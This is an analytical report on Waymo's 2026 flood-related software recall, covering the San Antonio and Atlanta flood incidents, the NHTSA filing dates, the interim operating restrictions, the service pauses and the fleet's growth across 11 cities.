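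The three explanations are compatible, and a simple model combines them. In this model, *p* is the estimated probability that the water is too deep, *L* is how bad it would be to drive into deep water, and *C* is how bad a needless stop would be. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If losing the car is 100 times as bad as a needless stop on a quiet street, the ADS should stop there whenever *p* exceeds 1%. If the engineers treat a needless stop on a fast road as ten times as bad as one on a quiet street, the threshold on the fast road rises to 10%. An ADS that estimates *p* at 5% would stop on the quiet street and continue on the fast road, probably at a lower speed.

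The numbers are invented, and Waymo may not make the decision this way at all. Still, the model reproduces the defect as Waymo described it, without assuming a broken sensor or any special error about water. In the model, the problem could be fixed in several ways. Better depth estimates would move *p* closer to 0 or 1. Weighing the harms differently would lower the threshold on fast roads. Braking earlier and more gently would make stopping less dangerous.

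### Needless stops and missed floods

Waymo's cars also make the opposite mistake of stopping for passable water. In early May a Waymo stopped for water on North Lamar in Austin and blocked traffic, forcing other vehicles to go around it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road*, which relied on a viewer's video. Traffic Technology Today reported that witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. If they were right, the water was passable, at least in that lane, and the other vehicles were good evidence of that. An ADS could avoid some needless stops by judging the depth from how far the water comes up the wheels of vehicles ahead.

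On a fast road, a needless stop can cause a crash. TxDOT assumes a driver travels 147 feet before starting to brake, so someone following a Waymo more closely than that could hit it even if both vehicles brake equally hard. A driver who comes around a bend and finds the Waymo already stopped needs about 300 feet of clear view to stop in time, and more if the road is slippery. Waymo therefore has a safety reason to avoid stopping on such roads, and a rule to stop for all water would be a bad fix.

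Needless stops could also outnumber useful ones. Suppose one in every thousand stretches of water that a fleet encounters is deep enough to be dangerous. If the ADS stops correctly for that one but also stops for 1% of the harmless ones, it will make about ten needless stops for each flood it avoids. False detections like those in the Brisbane tests would add more needless stops, on roads with no water.

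Even so, ten gentle stops seem better than driving into one deep flood. Most needless stops would only cause a delay, and Waymo can reduce the danger of stopping by braking early, turning on the hazard lights and pulling out of the lane where there is room. Remote assistance can then help the car find another route. Once a car is in a strong current, the ADS and a remote worker may both be unable to do much, since both depend on the tires gripping the road. The San Antonio car was empty, but the same software also drives passengers. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of flood-related deaths in the United States involve people who drive or walk into floodwater.

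Slowing down is a sensible compromise between the two errors as long as the ADS uses the extra time to decide whether to continue. A lower speed preserves grip in shallow water and shortens the distance needed to stop before deep water. But if the ADS still cannot determine the depth when the car reaches the water's edge, continuing at reduced speed does little to limit the harm, because water deep enough to float the car will do so even at 10 mph.

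## What Waymo filed with the regulator and what it changed

When Waymo reported recall 26E026 to NHTSA, it had only an interim remedy, the operating restrictions it had imposed on the day of the San Antonio accident. It wrote that it was still developing the final remedy.

### The recalled systems

The published version of the Part 573 report is four pages long, and Waymo left much of the form blank, including the fields for the cause, the part number, the type of remedy, and any warning signs of the defect. Waymo described the danger in a single sentence, saying that entering an untraversable flooded road can lead to a loss of control. In its reply, NHTSA added that this raises the risk of a crash or injury.

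Waymo counted 3,791 recalled automated driving systems, one for each car that could drive without a human. It based the count on its records of each car's capabilities and software, and excluded systems in cars that needed a human driver. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) treated the figure as Waymo's whole US fleet. The fleet was larger if it also included cars that needed a human driver, and Waymo's wording suggests that it did.

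The estimate that 100% of these systems had the defect is less alarming than it sounds, because every copy of a program has the same flaws and the estimate for a software recall will usually be 100%. With a mechanical part, a maker often has to recall many sound vehicles to catch a few bad ones. If a supplier made one weak batch of bolts and nobody recorded which cars got them, the maker might recall 10,000 cars to find 200, and would enter 2% on the form.

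A Waymo that spent all spring on dry roads in Phoenix had the same defect as the car in San Antonio, so the figure doesn't measure how often a car would drive into a flood. Waymo's chronology lists one event.

Waymo gave the production dates as 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. The end date is when Waymo changed its operating limits; nothing changed that day in how the cars were made. The Washington Times (2026) understandably took the range to be when the cars were made. Waymo defined the recalled product as the ADS "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so a car that entered the fleet on 21 April with identical driving software fell outside the recall. This definition treats the operating limits as part of the product.

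Most of the recalled systems must have been from Waymo's older fifth generation, so the flood problem was not just an early fault in its newest system. The sixth generation had been driving without a human only since February, almost four years after the first production date on the form.

Waymo did not divide the 3,791 recalled systems between the generations, but its June recall over freeway construction zones allows a rough estimate. That recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems produced up to 19 May, according to the report NHTSA published. This was 80 more than the total for both generations on 20 April, four weeks earlier. Waymo confirmed passing 2,000 cars in September 2025, according to The Next Web, which implies growth of around 220 cars a month. If that pace continued and every new car was fifth-generation, at most about 140 of the 3,791 systems were sixth-generation, or less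 than 4%.

### The dates and the five-day deadline

Press accounts disagree about when Waymo filed the recall, partly because the official documents have several dates on them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 April | The accident; Waymo restricts its whole fleet |
| Friday 24 April | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| Thursday 30 April | Waymo files its report, by its own account |
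| Friday 1 May | NHTSA's date for Waymo's report |
| Wednesday 6 May | Submission date on the published report |
| Monday 11 May | NHTSA's acknowledgement letter |
| Tuesday 12 May | NHTSA announces the recall on social media |

The five-working-day deadline fell on Friday 1 May. Waymo gave its filing date as 30 April, according to ABC13 and FOX 4 News' *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. NHTSA used 1 May in its letter. The dates might differ because a report sent from California late on Thursday evening would have reached Washington on Friday. Waymo met the deadline on either date.

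The 6 May date that Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* gave for the flood report is probably that of a later version. A first filing on that day would have been three working days late. The article also attributed the report to NHTSA, although Waymo wrote it. Waymo's report on the freeway recall has two dates as well. NHTSA's letter about that recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dated the report to 12 June, but the version now public has a submission date of 2 July because Waymo had updated it. If Waymo also revised the flood report, it did so before NHTSA wrote to ask for a final remedy, and the revision still lacked one.

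Waymo's timing looks harder to defend under the stricter "should have known" wording in NHTSA's public guide. If Waymo had known enough on the night of the accident, its report would have been due on Monday 27 April. One could argue for an earlier deadline, because high water had stranded another of its cars in San Antonio two weeks before the accident.

That argument is weak, because one accident rarely establishes a defect. Waymo had to find out whether its software would do the same thing elsewhere, and four days is quick for that. NHTSA did not complain about the timing in its letter, but such letters are routine checks for completeness, so this is only slight evidence that the agency was satisfied.

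The press also muddled the order of events. The Next Web reported on 12 May that federal regulators had identified the flaw, but according to Waymo's chronology, the company restricted its cars and decided on the recall without prompting from NHTSA. The agency wrote that all affected cars had received the interim update "by April 20, 2026", and several outlets repeated the phrase. Waymo imposed the restrictions after the car drove into the water, but the phrase could give the impression that they were already in force.

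### What the restrictions prevent and what they miss

The weather controls and map changes in the interim remedy keep Waymo's cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding is likely. Waymo called the excluded conditions "additional", so it already had some limits on driving in bad weather before 20 April. Those limits had not kept the San Antonio car out of the storm.

Waymo has not published the list of roads, the amount of rain that triggers a closure, or how long a closure lasts. It monitors National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that the alerts are among the signals it uses.

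Suppose forecasters issue a flash flood warning at 4:00 pm, and Waymo immediately closes the flood-prone fast roads in the warned area to its cars. At 4:20 a creek floods a 45 mph road where the road dips under a railway bridge, a spot Waymo has marked on its map. Because of the restrictions, a robotaxi bound for the airport takes another route, and its ADS does not have to recognize the flood, judge its depth or stop in a fast lane.

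Small changes to the story can defeat them.

| Change to the storm | Do the restrictions keep the car away? |
|---|---|
| The creek covers the road at 3:45, before the warning | Only if other signals trigger the closure or the road is always closed to Waymo's cars |
| A blocked drain floods a fast road that Waymo has not marked | Only if the warning closes every fast road in the area |
| The car is already on the marked road at 4:00 | Only if it can turn off before the dip |
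| The warning ends at 6:00 but the creek keeps rising | Only if Waymo keeps the road closed for longer |
| Water covers a 25 mph street | Probably not, since the restrictions concern faster roads |

On higher-speed roads, a car that gets past the restrictions still responds to water as it did before, so it may slow down and drive in. The early flood in the first row resembles what happened in Atlanta a month later. The late flood is also realistic, because Salado Creek crested at 6:15 on the morning after the April storm.

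Closing more roads for longer would let Waymo cover more of these cases, but it would also prevent many trips that the cars could have made safely, because most roads in a warned area stay passable.

The number of accidents depends on how often the cars meet impassable water on fast roads and how likely they are to drive into it. Restrictions reduce only how often they meet it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet would meet 20 such floods a year and drive into half of them, causing ten accidents. Restrictions that prevent 80% of the encounters would leave four encounters and two accidents. If the company then doubled its fleet under the same conditions, it would have four accidents a year.

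A software fix reduces the chance that a car will drive into floodwater when it encounters it. If that chance fell from 50% to 5%, the original fleet would have one accident a year without restrictions and one every five years with them. Waymo would thus have good reason to keep some restrictions even after fixing the software.

The restrictions may also make the fix harder to develop, because cars that avoid floods collect little data about them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Waymo needs such data and will probably have to do a lot of driving to get it, some of it with people driving. Simulation and test drives with a specialist at the wheel could provide some of the missing data.

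### Safeguards in place and safeguards promised

In its public statement about the recall, Waymo said it was "working to implement additional software safeguards" and had "put mitigations in place", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). The mitigations, which match the interim remedy in the filing, were tighter limits on driving in intense rain and on access to areas where flash floods might occur. The software safeguards were not yet in place, and Waymo did not explain whether they would help the cars judge water depth, stop sooner or do something else.

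Waymo's public statement was milder than its filing, which reported a defect. The company told reporters that it had found "an area of improvement" and was filing a "voluntary software recall", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* (2026). "Software recall" fairly describes where the fault lay, but readers could easily assume that a software fix came with the recall.

Several outlets made that assumption. Electrek announced an over-the-air (wireless) fix in the headline of *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026), but acknowledged in the article that the full remedy was unfinished. It also presented the weather limits as examples of the promised software safeguards, although Waymo had kept the two separate. Fox Business wrote that Waymo had moved quickly with a software update.

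These accounts are partly right. The cars receive map changes electronically, and Tolomia's description of a stopgap software update that curtailed operations is close to accurate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) gives the clearest account, reporting that Waymo had added constraints while it worked on a permanent fix.

The same confusion appears in coverage of the Atlanta flood. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* dated the recall to 8 May and described a patch that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks before the flood. But the restrictions had already been in force for a month when the flood happened.

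Waymo filed the flood recall before it had developed a fix. Electrek praised the recall as a model for the industry because Waymo can update every car at once, so none has to wait months for a repair. That is a real advantage, but only once the fix is ready. Electrek compared the case with Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025, but according to the report NHTSA published on that recall, all the affected cars already had the updated software by the time of the report.

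### The final remedy

In its letter of 11 May, under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", NHTSA told Waymo to describe the recall remedy in an amended Part 573 report. It repeated the demand in capital letters but set no date. The deadline for supplying missing details starts only when Waymo confirms them, so the company would not break Part 573 merely by taking a long time to develop a remedy.

NHTSA was more lenient in June, when its acknowledgement letter for the freeway defect did not demand an amended report. Waymo had not finished that remedy either, but its first report, as NHTSA published it, listed the type of remedy as software and outlined what the new software would do. A brief outline seems to have been enough, and Waymo had not provided one for floods.

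Waymo finished the freeway remedy quickly. It began updating the software on 16 June, had updated every driverless car by 29 June, and filed an amended report on 2 July, 24 days after its Safety Board decided on the recall. Construction zones may be an easier problem than flooding, because a car can learn to recognize cones and signs, while the depth of floodwater is hard to see.

Web searches up to 6 December 2026, 226 days after the Safety Board's decision on the flood recall, found no amended report or quarterly progress report for 26E026. Search engines can miss documents on NHTSA's recall page, so Waymo may have filed one or both.

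It is unclear when the first quarterly report was due. NHTSA's letter bases the date on the quarter in which the maker notifies purchasers, but Waymo had no purchasers to notify. If the first reporting quarter was the quarter of the filing, the first report was due by 30 July and the second by 30 October.

Waymo may have fixed the defect without publicly calling the fix a final remedy. According to Transport Topics, it was still working on further software updates for flooded roads in May. In September, it announced significant software changes for its return to San Antonio. If those changes were the final remedy, Waymo should have filed an amended report within days. It apparently has not, which suggests that it considers the work unfinished, unless the report was filed and overlooked.

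Flooding still disrupted the service in November. On the 18th, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo had paused rides in the city after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. It is unclear what the speed limits on those streets were and whether the cars drove into deep water or stopped short of it. If they stopped short, the jams could be a side effect of more cautious software.

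## The Atlanta flood of 20 May 2026 and the service pauses

Eight days after NHTSA announced the recall, an empty Waymo got stuck for about an hour on a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo's interim restrictions were already in force.

More than two inches of rain fell on the city during the Wednesday rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Local reports cited in The Watchers' *Flash floods strand vehicles and suspend Waymo robotaxi operations in Atlanta, Georgia* (2026) put the total at three to five inches within the first few hours. Leaves and dust that had built up during a long dry spell clogged the drains. Water blocked every lane of the Downtown Connector, the freeway through the middle of the city, and a passing couple rescued a woman stranded on top of her car.

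### The empty car on North Avenue

Fire officials found two empty vehicles, one of them the Waymo, in a flooded street on the North Avenue corridor. Tolomia quoted Waymo as saying that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". That could describe a car that stopped at the water's edge, which would have been the right response.

Most reports give a different account. ABC News reported in *Waymo's self-driving car drives into flood waters in Atlanta* (2026) that the car stalled after driving into the water, and Transport Topics reported that it drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Tolomia attributed the car's entry into the flood to Waymo itself. According to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), footage showed a Waymo stopped in water almost up to its headlights.

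Both versions can be true if the car drove into the water and then stopped, because Waymo's sentence leaves out where it stopped. The flood came up quickly, so the water might also have risen after the car stopped somewhere shallow. But Waymo doesn't appear to have offered that explanation, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, which drew on a company spokesperson's account, also reports that the car got stuck in the floodwater. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the ADS stopped the car there or the water disabled it.

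Headlights on an SUV are usually at least two feet above the road, so the water was probably at least about 17 to 19 inches deep, the depth at which a Jaguar I-PACE would start to float. The San Antonio car ended up in a creek, but the Atlanta car stayed on the street, perhaps because water from blocked drains tends to pool, whereas a flooded creek has a strong current. If so, the milder outcome was due more to the location than to anything the ADS did.

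### A passenger's two and a half hours

Waymo said the empty car was the only one it had to recover in Atlanta, and that the flooding "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Rachael Knudsen, the newspaper videographer whose account of remote assistance conflicts with Waymo's, was in one of those. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours and that the car got stuck three times in southwest Atlanta.

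The first time, the car turned into a flooded church parking lot while pulling over for safety. About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road at what Knudsen called normal speed. It jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then pulled out of the water by itself. The third time, under a bridge near Mechanicsville, other cars were getting through easily in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck.

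Knudsen said a customer service agent reversed the car out of the parking lot and again from under the bridge. After the story appeared, Waymo replied that its staff can suggest maneuvers but its cars "are not remotely piloted". She got an app notification that roadside help would arrive in 54 minutes. Atlanta riders book Waymos through Uber's app, and a human Uber driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Waymo said her car later drove on without a tow.

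She gave WSB-TV (2026) a slightly weaker account, in which the car did not slow down as much as she expected before it hit the water, and the pool was not "incredibly deep". A passenger can easily misjudge speed, so the car may have slowed a little. But if "normal speed" is right, the car near Morehouse College behaved worse than the one in San Antonio, which slowed down. Its ADS either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV that heavy rain and water can scatter a lidar's laser light.

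The sensors are a less likely explanation for the mistake under the bridge. Other cars were visibly driving through the left lane, so an ADS that tracks every vehicle around it had good evidence about which lane was shallower. It either did not use that evidence or gave more weight to something else, such as the lane it needed for its route.

### Floods that come before the alert

Waymo blamed the speed of the storm. It told FOX 5 Atlanta that the empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory. According to The Watchers, warnings covered much of the city from 6 pm to 11 pm, so Waymo's account fits those times if the car got stuck before 6 pm. The Next Web said the event happened on Wednesday evening, which would leave little time before the warnings began, but Waymo has not published the hour.

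The company added that official alerts are "just one of the inputs" it uses to monitor the weather. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because the other inputs must have failed too. Waymo conceded to FOX 5 Atlanta that the car got stuck before any other internal trigger could take effect. The Next Web's claim that Waymo's monitoring had no signal to act on is probably too generous, because two inches of rain is itself a signal, and Waymo's cars were driving in it.

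Waymo has known for years that outside weather data is too coarse for its purposes. Its blog post on the subject (Waymo, 2022) pointed out that weather stations are typically at airports and that conditions can differ over short distances, such as between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. The post also introduced Waymo's own weather map. Even a perfect rain map would not have been enough to predict the flooding in Atlanta, because clogged drains helped cause it, and the same amount of rain might have run off harmlessly a month earlier.

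Alerts work when they arrive in time. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of an early-morning flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But a burst water main can flood a road without warning on a dry day, when no weather-based restrictions are in effect, and the first car to arrive can rely only on its own sensors and driving software. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to this kind of flooding, and the company did not answer.

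Once one Waymo reaches deep water, the company could close that road to the rest of its fleet within minutes, whatever caused the flood. Knudsen's ride suggests that Waymo did not do this quickly enough in Atlanta, or did not close enough streets. When her car got stuck in the parking lot, Waymo had direct evidence of flooding in that part of the city and no longer needed an alert, but the car then drove into two more floods. If she set out at 3:30 pm or later, her ride was also still under way when the official warning began.

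In the company's defense, a car with a passenger cannot simply stop in the road and wait for a storm to end, and this one first got into trouble while looking for a safe place to pull over. However, a late alert explains why the car encountered the first flood on the passenger's route much better than it explains why the car encountered the third.

### Whether the recall covered what happened

Waymo limited the recalled defect to higher-speed roads, so the speed limit where the car got stuck matters. Atlanta lowered its default limit to 25 mph in 2020, according to Midtown Alliance (2020), a local business and civic group. But Brasuell (2020) noted in *Atlanta Lowers Speed Limits Citywide* that the default applies only where no other limit is posted. The reports on the stuck car don't give the posted limit on North Avenue, and nearby limits vary. Midtown Alliance found a posted limit of 35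 mph on part of Spring Street, also in Midtown.

If the speed limit on North Avenue is 25 mph, it could hardly count as a higher-speed road, and the recall would not cover the accident. If the limit is 35 mph, whether the recall covers the accident would depend on a threshold that Waymo has not published. The only example Waymo has given is the 40 mph road in San Antonio.

Waymo has not said whether the Atlanta car detected the water and slowed down before entering it, as the San Antonio car did. If it failed to detect the water, that is a different problem from the one Waymo reported to NHTSA. Knudsen's account of the road near Morehouse College fits a detection failure better than it fits the reported problem.

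Waymo's explanation suggests that it saw a connection to the recall. It told reporters that it had put flood precautions in place with the recall, and that this storm had outpaced them. If Waymo had thought the street was too slow for the recall to apply, it could have given that simpler answer. This is only indirect evidence, because press officers do not always choose their words with a defect report in mind.

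Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, wrote that a car had entered floodwater despite interim safeguards. This is more accurate than The Next Web's headline, "the software patch didn't work", which is wrong as a claim about a repair because, according to the same article, no permanent fix existed.

The criticism has some merit when applied to the restrictions. If North Avenue counts as a higher-speed road, the restrictions failed to keep cars away from the water. If it doesn't, the restrictions did not fail, but the recall is too narrow because Waymo's cars also have trouble with floods on slower streets. The second possibility is arguably worse for Waymo, since robotaxis do much of their driving on ordinary city streets.

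### The cities where Waymo stopped

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the flood and soon did the same in Texas, where forecasters expected severe weather. A Bloomberg report in Transport Topics dated the pauses in Austin, Dallas and Houston to Thursday 21 May. The Washington Times reported that Waymo announced the Texas pauses on Friday. Thursday is more likely, because Tolomia and Alvarez also report that service in Dallas and Houston stopped that day.

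| City | Start of pause | Return of riders |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | After the flood of 20 May | Wednesday 27 May |
| Austin | 21 May | Late May, by Waymo's account |
| Dallas | 21 May | Late May, by Waymo's account |
| Houston | 21 May | Late May, by Waymo's account |
| San Antonio | Late April | September |

Semafor counted six cities, and Alvarez's list of four leaves out Austin. On Thursday Waymo also suspended freeway rides in four other cities because of a separate problem with construction zones, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). Street service continued there.

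It is uncertain when the Texas pauses ended. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) later cited a Waymo statement that service had resumed in every city where it had stopped. This cannot have been true of San Antonio, where riders waited until September. WSB-TV (2026), reporting on the same restart, wrote that each paused city would resume according to local conditions, which suggests that some had not yet resumed.

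Waymo justified the Atlanta restart by citing its weather monitoring and did not announce a software fix. After the flood, it had said it would use what it learned to refine its operations in extreme weather and improve the cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods. A week is very little time to write and test such a change, so the cars that returned on 27 May probably had much the same weakness as before.

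Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature. She wanted regulators and Congress to require companies to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they put cars on Atlanta's streets. Her firm might profit from suing companies like Waymo, but the proposal deserves an answer, because the recall process begins only after someone has found a defect. Such a test would be difficult to design, since handling one staged flood would be little evidence that a car could handle a muddy underpass at night.

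Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who thinks Waymo needs more data on floods, told Transport Topics that in the short term "a pause is the responsible and right thing to do". He did not think it could last, because people still need to get around in bad weather. Like the interim restrictions, a pause depends on anticipating the flooding. Waymo stopped service in Texas before the storms came, but in Atlanta it stopped after its cars were already in the water.

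### NHTSA's response

NHTSA said little in public. A spokesperson said the agency knew about the incident, was in contact with Waymo and would take "appropriate action if necessary", according to Alvarez, quoting the technology news site TechCrunch. The statement was close to a stock answer and did not address whether the flood fell within the recall.

A recall query would not have suited the situation well, because Waymo had not yet supplied its final remedy. NHTSA could instead have asked whether the defect extended to slower roads or to water that the cars failed to detect. To answer either question, it would have needed data from the Atlanta cars, such as their speeds and when they first detected the water. NHTSA's statement did not mention a request for that data.

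### San Francisco in November

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on Wednesday 18 November, and Waymos held up traffic, at least one of them after stopping short of the water. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that water was spouting from manhole covers at Oak and Cole streets at about 10:20 am. The Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed the scene, complained to the company that its car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes and was creating a hazard.

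Another rider, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support. The trip went badly, but the car apparently kept stopping for flooded streets instead of driving into them, whereas Knudsen's car in Atlanta had got stuck in water three times.

The evidence doesn't show that the software changes Waymo announced in September for San Antonio led a Waymo to stop for the Oak Street flood in San Francisco. A Waymo had also stopped for passable water in Austin in early May, before any such change. The water on Oak Street may simply have been easier to see, since it was gushing out of the ground in daylight.

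The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents based on press reports, lists a second Waymo as disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater elsewhere on Bayshore Boulevard at about 10:35 am, so water in the area was deep enough to trap vehicles. "Disabled" might mean that the Waymo drove into floodwater, or only that it stopped and could not continue.

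Frazer guessed that too many people were calling customer support at once. He may have been right, and remote assistance, which had only about 70 agents on duty at a time in February, could be overloaded in the same way. Cars normally run into difficulties at different times, but a storm can cause problems for many of them within the same half hour, so agents may be in shortest supply when the cars most need help.

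Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service. The pause began at about 11 am, about 40 minutes after the scene on Oak Street, and Barmann wrote that it lasted the rest of the day. Running fewer cars would have reduced the number of blockages, but each remaining car was as likely as before to cause one.

Five days later, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, Waymo stopped Bay Area service as a precaution, having announced the pause on Sunday, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company cited public safety advisories, forecasts of severe atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain, and "King Tides", the highest tides of the year. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed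 the decision and said the pause would continue indefinitely.

Waymo could plan this pause because tide tables give the highest tides long in advance and forecasters had already warned of the storms. It could not plan a pause for the Atlanta storm, which it called "unpredicted".

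## Waymo's expansion to 11 cities in May 2026

On 13 May 2026, the day after NHTSA announced the flood recall, Waymo said that within weeks it would cover more than 1,400 square miles across 11 American cities, none of them new. It enlarged its Miami service area that day and said Austin, Atlanta, Houston and the San Francisco Bay Area would follow.

### The 11 cities

Waymo opens a city in stages. According to a July post by Waymo on four later cities, its cars first drive with a specialist at the wheel and then without one. At that second stage, only employees can ride. Waymo then invites members of the public from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to anyone with the app. Waymo includes a city in its count once the invited riders start. In June, a page on Waymo's website listed 32 cities, from Sacramento to Tokyo, but most of them had no public service.

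Waymo first opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). San Francisco was the second city to drop its waiting list (Axios, *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco*, 2024). Los Angeles followed after eight months of limited service, during which the waiting list passed 300,000 people (Liedtke, 2024). In Austin and Atlanta, riders can get a Waymo only through Uber's app. Uber (2025) announced the Austin launch, and its head of autonomous mobility, Maredia (2025), announced the Atlanta launch in *Atlanta*.

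Waymo then opened six cities in under three months, all by invitation. Miami came first, in January, according to Tesla North's *Waymo’s Robotaxis Are Now Taking Public Rides in Miami* (2026). Four more opened on a single day in February, a first for the company according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville followed in April (Waymo, 2026).

| City | Invited riders from | Anyone from |
|---|---|---|
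| Phoenix | – | 8 October 2020, at first with a waiting list |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Before 2024 | 25 June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | 12 November 2024 |
| Austin | – | 4 March 2025, through Uber |
| Atlanta | – | 24 June 2025, through Uber |
| Miami | 22 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Orlando | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| Dallas | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
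| San Antonio | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Nashville | 7 April 2026 | June 2026 |

In mid-May, Waymo's service was open to anyone in seven cities and by invitation in Dallas, Houston and Nashville. The eleventh city was San Antonio, where Waymo had carried no passengers since the flood, so it was serving riders in ten cities on the day it announced its expansion to 11.

Press coverage of the recall gave other totals. Electrek and Traffic Technology Today both wrote that it affected all of Waymo's operating cities and named six: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, San Antonio and Atlanta. Waymo's report to NHTSA names no cities, so the list must have come from elsewhere. It matches the five cities Waymo served at the end of 2025, plus San Antonio. Somebody probably added the city in the news to an old list, and the mistake may have a single origin because the two articles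 use nearly the same words. A February article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) also named six cities, with Miami instead of San Antonio, but that list was correct for the period before that month's launches. Further down, Electrek's article mentions ten cities, which was the correct total until Nashville opened.

### Growth in the weeks around the recall

Traffic Technology Today dates the first San Antonio flood incident, near McCullough Avenue, to 4 April. Waymo opened Nashville three days later.

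| Week of | Waymo's growth | Floods and the recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | – | High water strands a car in San Antonio |
| 6 April | Nashville opens by invitation | – |
| 13 April | Miami and Orlando open to anyone; highway trips begin in Miami | – |
| 20 April | – | A flood carries off a second San Antonio car; Waymo restricts its fleet and decides on a recall |
| 27 April | – | Waymo files the recall |
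| 4 May | – | Date on the published version of Waymo's report |
| 11 May | Waymo announces larger areas in five cities | NHTSA announces the recall |
| 18 May | – | An empty car gets stuck in Atlanta; Waymo pauses service there and in Texas |
| 25 May | First public rides in the Ojai | Service resumes in Atlanta |

Waymo planned to nearly double its Houston service area from about 25 square miles to 50, according to Axios' *Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup* (2026). It would add East Downtown, the Texas Medical Center and NRG Stadium, among other areas. World Cup matches would begin at the stadium a month later. Riders still needed an access code. The tournament probably explains the timing, since Waymo was preparing for it in six host cities. But Waymo had filed the recall almost two weeks earlier and must have expected it to become public around the time of the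 expansion.

Waymo said the recall's software update would not disrupt service in Houston, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo could safely promise this because the interim restrictions were already in force. The promise did not cover weather disruptions, and eight days later Waymo paused its Houston service because of forecast storms. The restrictions could also lengthen some trips in heavy rain.

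Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* (2026) estimated that the expansion increased Waymo's service area by 27%, from a base of roughly 1,100 square miles. Its breakdown of that base leaves out Nashville, where Waymo already covered about 60 square miles. With Nashville included, the increase is closer to 21%.

### More cars and more miles

Waymo's recalls provide a rough count of its fleet, because each covered every car that could drive without a human and had the recalled software. The first covered 444 cars, according to *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024). The next two counts come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

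| Recall filed | Cars | When the recalled software was in use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Until December 2023 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Until about June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Until November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | August to November 2025 |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Until 20 April 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Autumn 2026 |

The 1,212 cars in the May 2025 filing had run software that Waymo began replacing in November 2024, so the count was about six months old when it was filed.

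Electrek and Traffic Technology Today both wrote that the fleet had nearly doubled since September 2025, when Waymo first acknowledged having more than 2,000 cars. But it already had 3,067 by November, according to the school bus report that NHTSA published. It added about 130 cars a month from then until the flood, which left the fleet well short of double its November size. Most of the increase from 444 to 3,791 came before Waymo opened service in any of the six new cities.

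Rides grew faster than the fleet. Waymo (2024) reported tens of thousands of trips a week in June 2024. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week, and Traffic Technology Today put the number at 500,000 in May. Waymo said in February that its 3,000 cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles each. That is about ten miles per ride, including miles driven without passengers. At that rate, 500,000 rides would mean about five million miles a week.

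### How a rare hazard becomes a regular one

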